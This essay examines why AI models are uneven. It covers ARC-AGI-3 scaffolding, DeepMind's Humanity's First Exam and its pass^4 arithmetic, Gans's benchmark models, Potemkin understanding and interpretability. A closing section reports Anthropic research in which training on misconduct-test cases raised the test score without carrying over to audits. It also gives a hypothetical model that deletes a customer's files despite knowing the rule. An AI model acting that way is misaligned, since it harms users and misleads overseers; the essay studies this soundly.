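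The meaning of "the model alone" changes over time, because techniques that begin as scaffolding can later become part of the model. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first wrapped around GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into o1. Even a minimal scaffold may favor some models over others. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features already available for Claude.

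ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores. It argues that the standard scaffold score shows how models compare under the same conditions, and the adapter score shows how well each model does with the memory features its maker designed. The gap between the two scores also shows how much a model depends on those features.

Code that an agent writes for itself is harder to classify. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize counts such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had nothing similar. But Astra worked out the rules and wrote the tools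 itself during the game, and the scaffold only gave it the means to run them.

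## Simple tasks that the strongest models still get wrong

Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that went online on 24 November 2026, avoids the dispute over scaffolds by allowing no tools. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, and it measures whether a model gets them right every time. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions written by experts.

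### How DeepMind chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues started from social media posts in which people had caught new models making elementary mistakes. From these posts, public lists of failures and elementary exams they built 500 trial questions, which they sorted into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or following an instruction about format. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, that had never been online. A seed had to meet three requirements:

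- It tests a single skill.
- At least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and two Gemini 3.1 models (Pro and Flash-Lite).
- It is easy to explain, a person can solve it without special knowledge, and a failure by a leading model looks absurd.

The final exam has 136 seed questions covering 20 of the skills. Each seed belongs to a family of four questions. The other three change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

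One public exam question includes a picture of a neon sign. The table lists that question in its first row, followed by three made-up examples of what related questions might look like.

| Question about the neon sign | Answer |
|---|---|
| What colour is the third letter of each word, in order? | Green; yellow; white; blue; blue |
| What colour is the second letter of each word, in order? | Five other colours |
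| What colour is the last letter of each word, from the last word to the first? | Five other colours |
| What colour is the third letter of each word on a different sign? | Depends on the sign |

### Sixteen right answers

The exam's main measure is family pass^4. A model passes a family only if it gets all four questions right on all four attempts, which makes 16 right answers. (Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also describes the standard as 16 right answers in a row.)

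DeepMind tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single attempt and scored 100% on family pass@4, the share of families a model solves at least once. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%.

A drop from about 97% to 85.8% may look as if it needs a special explanation, but a small error rate more than accounts for it. If a model answers correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

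family pass^4 = p^16

With p at 97%, that gives a 61% chance of getting a whole family right. The top models did much better than this, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families. The table compares three ways a model that is right 97% of the time could make its mistakes.

| Where the mistakes fall | Families solved at least once | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often on every question | 100% | 61% |
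| Always on 3% of families, never on the rest | 97% | 97% |
| One time in five on 15% of families, never on the rest | 100% | 85% |
| Actual average of the top five models | 100% | 85.8% |

The third pattern fits well, though others would too. Astra's own scores also support it. It got 2.2% of single attempts wrong, or about 0.35 wrong answers per 16 attempts. Since it made mistakes in only 7.6% of families, those families averaged 4.6 wrong answers each. If the errors were independent, the average would have been about 1.2.

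For the top models, this clustering suggests a limited number of weak spots, where a model is usually right but often wrong, rather than a missing ability or general inconsistency. The 100% on family pass@4 is weaker evidence than it seems, because if one right answer anywhere in a family is enough to count, a model could reach 100% without ever solving some of the variants.

The low scores also make the models seem less accurate than they are. A model that got 90% of answers right, with independent errors, would pass only about 19% of families, close to the weakest model's 18.6%. That model's errors probably cluster too, in which case its accuracy on single attempts is below 90%. With 136 families, Astra's score has a margin of error of four or five points either way from chance alone.

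### Questions picked because models had failed them

These rates don't estimate how often a model fails in everyday use, because a seed question entered the exam only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong. A question could also easily qualify by chance. Each model had four attempts, which makes 20 attempts per question. If every attempt had a 2% chance of a slip, about a third of all questions would produce at least one mistake and qualify.

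The choice of models for the filter may also affect the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam probably tests more weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models than of OpenAI's, which could explain part of Astra's lead.

A seed stayed in only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly. Even so, Faisal reports that the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, while Astra, the best model, got 97.8%. Astra made fewer mistakes than the average rater even though the questions were chosen because models fail them and people don't. A person who made errors independently at the raters' average rate would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People's errors surely cluster too, and a careful person can check an answer before giving it, but getting all 16 right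 is evidently hard for anyone.

DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 questions private to limit contamination. Its competition, which runs until 15 December, offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong. If DeepMind adds the winning questions to later versions of the exam, scores could fall without any model getting worse.

### Misread pictures

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the main kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

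Part of that share comes from the make-up of the exam. Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, so those questions would account for 58% of the mistakes if mistakes were spread evenly. They account for at least 73%, which means their error rate is at least about twice that of text-only questions. That is a clear weakness, but many of the mistakes are still on text-only questions.

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the model makes its mistake when it reads the picture. Written reasoning can correct a miscalculation, because all the numbers are in the text, but a model that has mistaken a yellow letter for a white one will reason from the wrong colour. Some of the medical models that misread scans failed in the same way. DeepMind didn't allow code, so a model couldn't enlarge part of a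 picture or count its objects with a program. The results therefore don't show how often an agent with such tools would make the same mistakes.

Simple questions in plain text have become a weaker test. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. Its makers once advertised that ordinary people beat every model. The human baseline is 83.7%, from nine participants, and the best model they cited, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%. They have since crossed out the claim.

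### Accurate but joyless

Fable 5.2 made at least one mistake in about a quarter of DeepMind's families. Mollick wrote that simple errors no longer explained where Fable fell short, but he based this on a handful of long jobs. In one, Fable turned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console with six games, on the first try and without public instructions. In another, it screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and planned a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick stopped that experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

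The clearest gaps appeared when Mollick asked Fable for a website based on a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The finished site covers 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, which he calls accurate and joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident readings of the poems' rhythm and word choice that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

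Mollick wonders whether this shows a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or a poor request. The last explanation doesn't fit the first version very well, because he had asked for something fun that wouldn't punish the reader. Still, a few projects can't show how common such lapses are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a broader test by the research group Epoch AI, which tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and Astra, the two models ranked highest on Epoch's general capabilities index.

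Mollick and DeepMind mostly measure different things. DeepMind repeatedly asked each model short questions, more than half of them about pictures, and counted every error. Mollick gave Fable long projects and judged the finished work. Fable could use tools, and on the Auden site it had other agents criticise the text and check the facts, so it could catch errors that DeepMind would have counted. Mollick would also probably miss a mistake that occurs once in a few dozen easy questions. The two accounts would conflict only if Mollick meant that simple errors had disappeared, and DeepMind's results show that they haven't.

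The two kinds of gap may have different causes. Karpathy's explanation is that models improve most where a machine can check the answer. This fits Mollick's examples well, since a program can't easily tell whether a website is dull. But it doesn't explain well why models miscount objects or misread clocks.

### What one score is worth to a particular user

A company that wants to use Fable or Astra has to work out which of these failures its own tasks would bring up. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models how a benchmark can mislead a company here. A benchmark has one mix of tasks and every organisation has its own. If a model is uneven, the same score can mean very different things for different users. The basic arithmetic fits on one line:

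loss in use − loss on the benchmark = Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ) · ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's average loss on tasks of type i, wᵢ is the share of those tasks in the organisation's work, and bᵢ is their share in the benchmark. The benchmark underestimates the model's average loss on the organisation's work when the tasks the model handles worst make up a larger share of that work than of the benchmark, and overestimates it when they make up a smaller share.

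Suppose a model gets 1% of text tasks and 5% of picture tasks wrong, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of both. The model's error rate on the benchmark is 3%. A law firm whose work is 95% text would see an error rate of 1.2%, and an insurer whose work is 90% photographs of damaged cars would see 4.6%. A new model that halved the errors on text would improve the benchmark score slightly, but the insurer's error rate would fall only to 4.55%. Halving the errors on pictures instead would bring it down to 2.35%.

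Gans concludes from this that an organisation may benefit from auditing its own mix of tasks before it commits to a system. The audit shows which fixes are worth paying for and helps the organisation decide when to introduce the system and when to check its output. Gans also concludes that companies that publish benchmark scores should break them down by type of task, so that users can apply their own weights.

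In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compare models on their benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they call it bad at software engineering, one of the 11 fields. A software company that relied on the overall score could therefore pick the wrong model. The benchmark deliberately leaves out government and real estate, so the score is an even weaker guide to performance in those fields.

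An earlier version of the theory, Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, makes a stronger claim, that users meet a model's weaknesses more often than an average suggests. It compares the model's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it can answer correctly. Between pylons the model has to guess from the nearest ones, and long spans are dangerous. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average that the walker experiences is

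0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A language model can have an acceptable average score and still fail badly on some simple tasks. Users who can't tell in advance which tasks it will fail shouldn't rely on it where a failure would be unsafe.

In Gans's full model, the pylons are scattered at random with an average density λ. The average gap between them is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, because a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. Doubling the density halves both averages, so the second is still twice the first. Gans uses this to explain why bigger language models can get better on average but remain just as uneven in relative terms. At any density, a user who can see the pylons can do better by relying on the language model only where the gaps are short. A language model that reliably indicates when its answers are uncertain can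 therefore be useful even if it would be too risky for someone who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

The bridge argument works only against a benchmark that counts every gap equally. A benchmark that samples tasks as users do will include long gaps as often as users meet them, so its average will be accurate. The assumption that gaps are scattered randomly is also strong, because a company that knows where its model is weak can train it on those tasks. The newer version of the theory makes a narrower claim, predicting a larger loss in use only when an organisation's most common tasks are ones the model handles badly.

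Which tasks a model gets wrong matters even more when a job has many steps. Rojas warns that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can fail most multi-step tasks. At 97% accuracy, a model would fail more than half of jobs with 23 or more steps if its errors were independent and it couldn't correct them. But errors on Humanity's First Exam weren't independent. A model could complete much longer jobs if every step avoided its weak spots, but it might fail much sooner if it repeatedly had to read positions from pictures.

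### Looking for isolated strengths

An average can hide strengths that matter for safety, as well as weaknesses. Morris and colleagues write that AI companies' safety frameworks focus mainly on spikes, meaning unusually strong abilities in areas such as hacking or biological weapons. They want tests to track both spikes and the floor, meaning the general level a model reaches across all skills. They worry that a rising floor makes dangerous abilities more likely, because a serious attack usually takes several skills, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. But someone who tracked only the floor could miss a sudden jump in one skill. An unexpected spike in finding software flaws, for example, could endanger banks and power grids before anyone had improved their defences. A spike in coding and related research skills could speed up the development of AI itself, even if the model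 remained weak elsewhere.

A safety test can't rely on the jaggedness index alone and has to look at the separate scores. A model that matches the average person on nine skills and is three standard deviations better on a tenth has an average score of 0.3 and an index of 0.9, whether the tenth skill is chess or designing a pathogen.

Unreliability offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker who can recognise a working result needs only one. If a model had a 5% chance of producing a working attack on each independent attempt, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of getting at least one working attack. Tests for dangerous abilities should therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with a large k.

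Morris and colleagues say that their proposals are their own opinion, not Google DeepMind's policy, and that researchers still need to establish how measures of jaggedness relate to actual harm.

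## Whether failure under perturbation shows a missing skill

When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, it may lack that ability, or it may have it and fail for some other reason. Harmless abilities raise the same problem. Many researchers, on seeing a model solve a problem and then fail a changed version, conclude that it never had the skill it seemed to show. Their argument has three steps:

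1. A model that has a skill will succeed on every equivalent version of a problem that requires it.
2. This model succeeds on one version and fails on an equivalent one.
3. This model therefore lacks the skill, and must have solved the first version in some other way.

The second step depends on the experiment, and experimenters have sometimes made mistakes. They added some clauses that they thought were irrelevant but that affected the answer, and strict marking made some older models look more sensitive to wording than they were. Such mistakes don't explain other failures, such as the swings in GPT-4's performance between nearly identical versions of the problem about Alice's brother. In those cases, the argument depends on its first and third steps.

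### Competence and performance

The first step assumes that a system with a skill will always show it, but people sometimes fail to show skills they have. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urges researchers to treat machines the way psychologists treat babies and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, revealing that they knew objects should fall. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract.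 So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with human children and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, this result is much better evidence that he lacked the skill than his failure to speak.

Firestone gives similar examples from image recognition. Some programs labelled random-looking patterns "crossword puzzle", but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "black and white stripes". People who had to pick from such labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. Firestone could think of no allowance that would explain another failure. Nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. All of these programs date from 2020 or earlier, and none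 was a language model.

Researchers have had a similar dispute over grammar in language models. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" must agree with "man". *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa were almost perfect at this when the noun and verb were side by side, but worse than chance when a phrase such as "near the cabinet" came between them. People generally do better, but they get instructions in these experiments, and the models got none. When a later researcher put two example sentences in the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla did at least as well as people. This shows that the first comparison was unfair, but not that GPT-2 had the skill, because Chinchilla is a newer and larger model.

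In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured how much such unfairness matters. A task demand is a difficulty unrelated to the skill under test. For example, putting a sum in a story adds a demand on reading, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters easier and harder ways to show the same skill. One test question asked how much a coat costs if a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer is $1.50, though $3 is tempting. The researchers had models either write an answer or only rank the right answer above the tempting one. In another test, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which one it gave a higher probability.

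If p is a model's accuracy, then

demand gap = ln[p_low / (1 − p_low)] − ln[p_high / (1 − p_high)]

where "low" and "high" refer to the task demands. A model that scores 60% by choosing and 30% by writing has a gap of 1.25, and one that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.81. Hu and Frank found that the gap tended to shrink as models grew, significantly so in three of their four tests. It also shrank during training. One model with 7 billion parameters, OLMo, showed its abilities earlier in training when the demands were low.

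Guessing could explain part of this. A model with no skill would get about half of the two-option questions right by luck but would almost never write the right answer that way, so it would have a large gap without any hidden ability. The tests that compare probabilities with direct questions avoid this problem. The gap in those tests still shrank as models got larger, clearly for predicting the next word but only just significantly for judging grammar.

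The claim that a model has a skill it failed to show could excuse any failure, so it should be tested by removing the suspected obstacle and checking whether the model then succeeds. Some of the earlier cases allow this test. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't list the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, it could still write a program to solve the puzzle, so it had the method. GPT-4 still struggled with disguised Blocksworld problems when it was given a key to the strange words, so the words can't have been its only difficulty.

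### The case that the skill is missing

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the failures reflect more than awkward test conditions. In her essay *Jagged Intelligence*, which shares its title with Karpathy's post, she points out that in people one skill often predicts similar skills. Someone who can solve a problem, for example, can usually still solve it when it is reworded. Because language models' errors are often strange and hard to predict, Mitchell concludes that any internal models of the world they may have are not like ours.

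She also describes how a system can be right for the wrong reasons. A neural network learned to distinguish malignant skin lesions from benign ones very accurately, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had often included one in pictures of malignant lesions. A fairer test would not improve the network's performance on photographs without rulers, since part of its apparent diagnostic skill was ruler detection.

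Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying in the autumn of 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." In 2023, Sutskever had argued that predicting the next word well requires learning about the world, and that neural networks were doing so. The two views are compatible, because a model may learn a great deal about the world and still need far more examples than a person to apply that knowledge in a new context.

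Lappin reaches a similar conclusion from tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Models score highly on questions that resemble their training data, but their scores fall quickly on others. Lappin takes this as a sign of powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning.

Mitchell and Lappin question how far a model's success justifies expecting further success. Their argument doesn't require that models have no abilities. It is strongest when someone can identify the shortcut behind the success, as with the ruler, and weaker when the only evidence is a drop in score. One of Mitchell's examples is the kiwi problem, a weakness that leading models had largely overcome by early 2026.

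### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) made this suspicion measurable in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then failed to produce the rhymes but, when asked, correctly answered that its words didn't rhyme. The researchers named this pattern after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

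They begin with the reason exams work for people. No teacher can check every haiku a pupil might write. But people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, for instance by thinking that the middle line has eight syllables, and a few good questions will expose those mistakes. In the paper's terms, an interpretation f is a rule that marks each piece of text as a valid use of a concept or not. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone S is a minimal set of questions for which

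if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who gets the keystone right must have understood the concept. But a model may have interpretations outside F_h, so it could get the whole keystone right and still have f ≠ f\*. In that case, an exam built for people would not test whether the model understands the concept.

The experiment used definitions as keystones. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept a model defined correctly, the researchers asked it to judge examples, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example. The "potemkin rate" is the share of these answers that were wrong. Random guessing gets half of the judgements right, so the researchers doubled the rate for that task to make a rate of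 1 equivalent to guessing.

They also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate prompt whether it was an example of that concept. They doubled the rate at which the models contradicted themselves, too. The figures in the table are not doubled, so each is an ordinary error rate.

| Model | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples | Contradicting itself |
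|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33.0% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the table, hardly ever contradicted itself, but it failed more than half of the editing tasks. Its mistakes look like a consistent misunderstanding of either the concepts or what the editing tasks required. GPT-4o and Claude contradicted themselves in almost a third of cases, so they can't have applied one interpretation throughout.

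A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that pupils often memorise definitions without being able to use them. If so, a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people. The researchers also tested no people, so nobody knows what a normal potemkin rate is. The post halves all the paper's figures on the grounds that doubling inflated them. But the paper doubled only the judging column of its main results, so the post's averages of about 20% for writing and editing should be about 40%. The post's author still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and doubts that people would do as poorly.

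Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this by testing longer keystones, with a definition plus several correct judgements. These barely improved the odds that a model "understood" a concept. But to count as understanding it, a model had to get ten further questions right. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would do so for only 35% of concepts. Some of the labels may also be debatable, since hired experts classified the examples of psychological biases from comments on a Reddit forum about overreacting.

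A second, automatic test starts from MMLU questions that a model has answered correctly. The model writes five related questions, answers them and then marks its own answers. The rate of disagreement, doubled, averaged 0.62, so the models' marking contradicted their own answers about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses mistakes that a model marks as correct. It is certainly a lower bound on mistakes of some kind, but not every mistake concerns the concept. In the paper's example, Claude was asked how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" and then marked that answer wrong. It may have misunderstood cousins or miscounted generations.

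All of these models date from early 2025 or before. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) provides newer evidence of a different gap. The models it tested could tell when a programming term appeared in the wrong context, but they judged definitions unreliably and rejected some correct ones. The researchers suggest that next-token training is better at teaching which words go together than how concepts relate. They proposed this after seeing their results, so it still needs a test on fresh data.

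### People fail equivalent problems too

The Potemkin argument works only if human misunderstandings are few and orderly. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, give a counterexample from Lupyan's earlier work. People who can correctly state how to tell even numbers from odd ones often mistake 798 for an odd number. If a correct definition is a keystone, those people have potemkin understanding, which the theory rules out for humans.

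Studdiford and Lupyan then compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday cause and effect. Each question described a short scene and offered two ways to complete it:

- The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder?
- The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder?
- Chicago is north of Ali. Ali turns around. Is Chicago now north or south of Ali?
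- The painting is north of Ali. Ali turns around. Is the painting now north or south of Ali?

People and models usually got the first question right and the second wrong, although only one word changes. Both also did better with distant cities than with nearby objects such as paintings, even though turning around moves neither. The people averaged 71%. Across 22 groups of questions, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the answers of Gemma-4-12B, an open-weight model that scored 61%. The other models matched people less closely. Inattention doesn't explain the human errors, because a second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, and wrote justifications for them.

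A few of the questions are harder to defend. When the soup was changed to coffee, 79% of people chose "colder", but when it was changed to stew, fewer than 1% did. If almost everyone disagrees with the official answer, the question may be flawed. It's unclear from the scene whether the stew is hot to begin with, and people may reasonably assume that someone who turns on a stove is about to cook. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge some ambiguity, but they score every such response as an error.

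To find out what makes models resemble people, they looked at attention heads, which the paper also calls neurons. For each scene they wrote two kinds of variant. One changed the relation that decides the answer, such as "north" to "south". The other changed only the content, such as "painting" to "mountain". They then ran the original scene with the output of a single head replaced by its output on a variant:

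1. If the swap changes the model's answer mostly when the relation has changed, the head is abstraction-sensitive.
2. If the swap changes the answer mostly when only the content has changed, the head is content-sensitive.

Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly destroyed the resemblance to people, while switching off the abstraction-sensitive ones did less harm than switching off random heads. This pattern held across the 15 open-weight models that Studdiford and Lupyan examined. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. However, the result partly follows from the method. Human accuracy varied with content, so removing the heads that make a model's answers vary with content was likely to reduce the match. The stronger evidence is that the content-sensitive heads also contributed more to the models' accuracy.

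The comparison with people seriously weakens the first step of the argument. If a skill must work in every equivalent version of a task, then many adults don't know that a painting stays where it is when they turn around. As Studdiford and Lupyan point out, the same people can step back and see their mistake, so they have the competence but often don't use it.

The comparison is less helpful for the best models in the study. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above the participants. Their answers resembled the participants' less because they avoided common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan didn't examine these models internally, so they draw no firm conclusion about whether such models reason more abstractly. The study's results also don't justify discounting failures that people rarely share, such as misidentifying which letter of a neon sign is yellow.

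### Evidence from inside models

Whether behaviour alone could settle if a skill is missing depends on what "understanding" means. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes ability-based accounts, on which a machine understands something if it behaves in the right ways and does well on benchmarks. People who also care how a model gets its answers can learn more by examining its internal workings, which often don't fit a simple division between having a skill and lacking it.

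Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, tested four open-weight models, including Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models combined many simple rules of thumb, rather than following a general procedure like the column subtraction taught in schools or recalling memorised answers. In each middle and late layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, accounted for most of the layer's contribution to the answer, and 91% of these followed such rules. One neuron, for example, became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the probability of numbers in that range.

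Such rules can together produce an exact answer even though no single rule performs the subtraction. In a simplified example for 226 − 68, one rule favours results from 150 to 180, as that neuron did, and two invented rules favour results from 140 to 165 and results that end in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three, so it gets the most support.

A model like this relies on more than memory but lacks a general method. If it fails on one pair of numbers, its rules may not cover that pair well, but the failure doesn't show that it solved the others by luck or recall. The third step of the argument doesn't fit this case because it treats a skill as something a model either has or lacks. However, these models had to give the whole answer as a single token. A model that writes out its working, or runs a program, can follow the school procedure however its neurons handle short sums.

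Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose a more general account. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search with no fixed target. The researchers trained another in the usual way to reproduce the same picture. Because the networks only draw, each neuron's activity can be shown as an image. The two networks had identical outputs but were organised very differently. The Picbreeder network built the picture from reused parts, while the trained one built it from disconnected and redundant pieces.

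Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured, because several separate mechanisms do the job of one, and entangled, because changing one feature also disturbs others that should be independent. They compare it to a program full of copied code, where correcting one copy leaves the others unchanged. If a language model handled arithmetic separately in calculus and in physics, its arithmetic could improve in one subject without improving in the other, and changing the setting of a problem could change the model's answer.

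This would explain much of the jaggedness, but for large models it is only a hypothesis, because the direct evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. There is also some evidence against it: QwQ-32B adapted to invented names in Blocksworld, which suggests that a model can combine separate pieces while it reasons.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, approached the question by damaging models. They took eight open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 16 short-answer tasks. They then added noise to the weights, deleted some weights, silenced neurons or removed layers, and also applied three methods that engineers use to make models smaller. For each task and answer format, they measured the share of the model's original ability that remained, after allowing for guessing,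 and fitted the formula

share remaining = exp(−n · h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task. With h at 0.5, a task with a fragility of 0.5 keeps 78% of its score and a task with a fragility of 2 keeps 37%.

Tasks failed in much the same order whatever the damage. Within a model, the tasks' fragilities under two kinds of random damage typically had a correlation of 0.90. A task tended to fail early if the intact model had given the right answer only a slightly higher probability than the most likely wrong one. In six of seven models, this margin predicted fragility better than the model's original accuracy did. Two tasks with the same score can therefore differ in how much damage it takes to make the model fail them.

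The damaged models also lost rare facts before common ones, and lost the ability to write an answer before the ability to choose one. When they had to write an answer twice, separated by a comma, 83% of their errors broke the required format, and 79% of those responses still contained the right answer. A strict test would have counted those responses as missing knowledge, as Hu and Frank would predict.

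Changing a prompt doesn't damage the weights, and Wang and Bagci didn't test whether weakly held answers are also the first to fail when the wording changes. The order they found also didn't hold for longer work such as step-by-step reasoning and writing code, where only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their expected place. Under one of the three compression methods, the order differed from model to model.

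### Proofs of open conjectures

The AI proofs of 2026 weaken the argument that failure under perturbation shows a missing skill. Claude's training data could not have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed, and Lean's checks rule out a text that merely looks like a proof. Whatever Claude contributed alongside Alpöge can't have been recall of the answer. The idea that language models only repeat what they have read is no longer tenable for mathematics.

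The proofs also count against a prediction by Kumar and colleagues, who expected fractured representations to do the most harm at the edges of human knowledge, where little training text exists, and to make models clumsy with new material there. Open conjectures lie at those edges. Frontier models may be less fractured than the small drawing networks, or enough attempts and a reliable checker may make up for the fracturing. Mathematics may also be a special case, because its answers are easy to check.

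However, a proof can't show that a model is competent everywhere, or even that it is reliable at mathematics. Finding one is evidence of a high pass@k but little evidence about pass^k. We would expect a person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis to be able to count the objects in a photograph, because people with the first ability almost always have the second. Mancoridis and colleagues are right that this kind of inference is unsafe for models, even if their own keystones are doubtful. Claude Fable 5.2, released in the same month as the proof, still made mistakes on DeepMind's elementary questions.

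It would be equally wrong to doubt the proof because of those mistakes. A checked proof is valid even if the model miscounts the objects in a photograph, and the miscount is still an error.

### Whether good conduct carries over

Training a model to behave well raises the same question as teaching it arithmetic, since no company can train it on every situation it will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a misconduct test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. The model had apparently learned little beyond how to act in that kind of case.

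Other training generalized further. Kutasov and colleagues taught a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is very different from acting. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

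The direct training resembles adding one-move boards to the sliding-puzzle model's data. Advice and explanations are closer to the random walks that helped the taxi model cope with detours, perhaps because advice and explanations give a model reasons that apply in many situations. But the score of about zero comes from one fictional test, and many other situations remain untested.

The difference between missing competence and poor performance also matters less for conduct. A model that can explain why it shouldn't delete a customer's files, but deletes them anyway in an unfamiliar setting, does the same damage as a model that never learned the rule. The distinction still helps the people who have to fix the model, because the first model may need practice applying the rule, while the second has yet to learn it.
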